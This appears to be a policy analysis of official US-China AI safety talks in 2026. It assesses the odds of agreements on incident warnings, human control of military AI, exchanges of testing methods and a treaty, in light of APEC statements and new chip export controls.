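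The figures for the lapse are also open to dispute, because elections can interrupt talks even when governments are willing to continue them. Biden's officials still wanted the second round, but Trump's incoming team dropped the dialogue. If a lapse occurred in 40 percent of the cases that ended in agreement, the chance of a formal agreement would fall to about 22 percent instead of 13. It would also be a mistake to treat the lapse and the gap as independent evidence, since the missing session is one reason the gap is so wide.

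### The readings after the restart

Trump's administration dismissed AI safety in 2025 but restarted official talks with China the next year. This suggests that the two governments are willing to talk and to announce that they have talked, though they don't yet seem willing to accept detailed obligations.

The restart should raise the estimated chance of a formal agreement, but probably not to its level before the lapse. Given the figures in the table, that would require restarts to be three times as common in cases that end in agreement as in those that don't. That ratio seems high, because governments also restart talks to have something to announce at a summit.

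The evidence only moderately supports the view that unofficial dialogues laid the groundwork for official ones. The experts had worked hardest on military AI, but the officials began with non-state actors and incident warnings. Human control of military AI came up in November, but so far without the detail of the experts' work. Alarm about Mythos better explains the timing of the official talks. In 2024, Project Syndicate suggested that dialogue might increase if AI risks materialised, just as Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

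Little evidence suggests that unofficial talks relieve the pressure for official ones. The governments resumed their dialogue while the unofficial series were still running. In the nuclear case, the Pentagon stopped paying for the semi-official meetings in 2019, and more than four years passed before an official session took place.

The events of 2026 fit most easily with the view that the gap is a poor guide to the chances of a formal agreement. But that view implies so little about what governments will do that the events of almost any year would have fit it. To judge the chances of an agreement, one has to look at what the leaders and their officials have said and done.

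### What Trump and Xi said about rules

On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Accounts differ on what kind of regulation he then opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

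Whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation matters a good deal for an agreement with China. The first would rule out strict rules of any kind, including ones that Washington and Beijing wrote together, while the second would rule out a worldwide regulator or a United Nations treaty but leave room for a deal between two governments. Euronews also reported that Trump had rejected global regulation, and that reading fits better with his promise the next day to work out joint guardrails with Xi. IANS noted that the excerpts mentioned no new executive action, bill or specific rule to withdraw.

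Xi sounds more open to an agreement. According to Xinhua's readout, he told Trump that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in July. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on. Calling for coordination commits Beijing to very little, and it makes China look responsible to countries that would like global rules.

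At APEC, Xi too described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth, urged wider adoption, and offered $20 million to support regional co-operation. Neither leader, then, is asking his own companies to slow down. They openly disagree about global rules, which makes a small bilateral agreement more likely than a broad one.

### The chip restrictions of November 2026

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, as Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened export controls on AI chips. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Under the new rules, as reported in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), advanced chips need a US licence before they can go to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless they are for data centres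 that American companies operate. Overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may face export restrictions themselves.

The rule is unusually explicit about its purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage about undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule gives another argument to the many Chinese experts on AI governance who, Project Syndicate reported in 2024, already saw American safety diplomacy as a possible "gambit to lock China into second place".

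The rule may also weaken the standing of Treasury Secretary Bessent, the chief American negotiator in the AI dialogue. The Commerce Department, which published the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. If so, the official who asks Beijing to share warnings about AI also runs a department that helped write the restrictions. However, Commerce had a motive to emphasise the Treasury's role, because the two departments were quarrelling in public over a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

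Even so, Xi met Trump on schedule and asked for more co-ordination on AI. China evidently did not make the talks depend on the chips, at least that week. Two dates in early 2027 will further test whether it keeps them separate. The tariff truce expires on 10 January, and the 90 days will run out in mid-February if they began when the administration announced the rule. China could respond at either point.

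A deal that traded chips for safety commitments looks even less likely than before. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, would remain the most advanced that China could buy. Congress is also pushing for tighter controls, so even a president who wanted such a deal would have trouble delivering the chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China.

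### Bessent's limits on co-operation

Bessent has set fairly clear limits on co-operation. In his speech of 10 November he said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times, though he expected them to take up new areas of risk management as AI advanced. After Shenzhen he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that competition had "nothing to do with" the understanding on military AI, AsiaOne reported.

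These remarks imply, roughly, that the administration will co-operate only where doing so does not slow American developers or help Chinese ones. A warning about an incident easily meets this condition, as does a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, as long as it remains general. An exchange of testing methods meets it only if the methods do not reveal how to build a better model. A treaty that limited what companies could develop would not meet it.

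Disputes over Taiwan also threaten the AI dialogue, perhaps more than chips do, because such disputes ended both attempts at official nuclear talks. According to Xinhua, Xi asked the United States at the Shenzhen meeting to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan, and Trump said he did not support its independence. That should help the AI dialogue for now, but another arms sale to Taiwan could undo the benefit.

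### The prospects for each kind of agreement

Asia Society's briefing, written before the September announcements, forecasts a process of at least one to two years leading to several modest measures instead of a single arms-control treaty. The table gives a similar assessment as of early December 2026. "Authority" means the power to carry out a promise as well as make one.

| Agreement | Verification | Authority | Domestic consent | Prospect |
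|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Little for a warning, but silence is hard to detect | Staffed offices and prompt reports from companies | No Senate vote if non-binding; companies must accept some disclosure | Best |
| Statement on human control | None for a general principle | Leaders command their armed forces | Easy to defend in both countries | Good, if Beijing confirms it in writing |
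| Exchange of testing methods | Both teams test the same model | Official evaluators with access to models | Confidence that secrets will not leak | Fair |
| Limits on military uses | Very difficult for software | Governments own the weapons, but armies must write new procedures | Support from armed forces and legislators | Poor, except for narrow rules |
| Binding treaty | Inspections or monitoring | Laws that bind private developers | Two-thirds of the US Senate; approval by China's leaders | Remote |

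#### Incident warnings

The two governments are closest to an agreement here, because both have published almost the same promise, the US in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in a separate text. To make it a formal agreement, they would have to put it into one document, preferably with a definition of an incident, a deadline and the names of the responsible offices. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes pointed out that public statements also left open what would happen after an alert.

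A government that receives a warning can usually investigate it, but an incident that the other government does not report is harder to deal with. Each side would learn of it only through its own intelligence, a leak or the damage. People on the Chinese side have reportedly raised the idea of penalties for not reporting, but these would not help much unless somebody could detect unreported incidents.

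The American government depends on companies for the information, so it can promise to share what it knows but cannot guarantee that it will know in time. A first agreement could reasonably accept this weakness, and regular test calls would at least show that someone answers.

#### Statements on human control

A joint statement could come even sooner, since it needs no staff or budget. The Lima statement already covers nuclear weapons, and the leaders could extend it to other major military operations when they meet in Miami in mid-December. The main obstacle is that Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's account of what they agreed in Shenzhen.

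A general principle contains little to verify, so the statement is easy to sign but has limited value. It would be more useful if each army then published what "human involvement" required of its own commanders, so that the other could compare this with what it saw in exercises. But the statement would then start to resemble a limit on military uses, and would face the same objections as such limits do.

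#### Exchange of testing methods

Singer thinks the governments should start here. He compares testing an AI model with crash-testing a car, but points out that models change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. A single exchange of documents would soon be out of date, so the two sides would need to keep meeting. They could discuss how to organise "red teams", the specialists who try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not let them share specialised biological knowledge or explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data.

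The two sides have more to exchange than they did in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Partly for this reason, Singer believes concern about extreme risks is no longer confined to the American side.

Institutions in both countries are less ready for a formal agreement than their researchers are. Trump's June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but developers can refuse, and some people in the industry already fear that the process will become licensing. China has no evaluator with clear power to examine its companies' models. Expert bodies on both sides could begin an exchange with officials present, and a memorandum could come later.

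Asia Society suggests that nuclear, chemical and biological misuse may be the most manageable early subject. The US Energy Department and its laboratories have worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and China's own AI safety framework lists the same kinds of misuse. Neither government wants weapons knowledge to spread to third parties. Cyberattacks are more urgent after Mythos but harder to discuss, because each side would be describing weaknesses the other might exploit.

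#### Limits on military uses

The problem of authority is smaller for military AI. The American government may struggle to regulate a private chatbot, but both governments can order their own forces not to use a weapon in a certain way. Compliance would be hard to check, because a software update could change how a drone behaves soon after an inspection.

Narrow rules have a better chance of being formally agreed than broad limits. Kahl's proposals on nuclear command systems and peacetime encounters would not restrict most military research. Each side would also notice some violations, although it might not be able to prove that AI was responsible. Broader limits would need support from commanders who expect AI to matter in a war over Taiwan, and there is no public sign of that support in either country.

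#### A binding treaty

A Project Syndicate commentary argues that AI is too broad a subject, and the governments' aims too different, for any single treaty. American law is another obstacle. The commentary argues that two 2024 Supreme Court decisions, *Murthy v. Missouri* and *Moody v. NetChoice*, support the idea that computer code can be protected speech, which would make it hard to restrict by law what developers release. The government has much more power where national security is involved. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, though that power does not extend to stopping Americans from building such a model.

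Winning consent for a treaty would be harder still. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if every senator votes, and many lawmakers want to be tougher on China. Trump has said he will not allow global rules that stifle AI. China's leadership could probably approve a treaty without an open fight, but it would have to accept foreign checks on companies and laboratories it considers strategically important. It rejected much smaller demands in the nuclear talks.

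A narrower binding agreement is conceivable. A president with the necessary legal authority could use an executive agreement to accept a duty to warn China of serious incidents. But the US government would still need Congress to act, or the companies to consent, to make sure it learned of the incidents.
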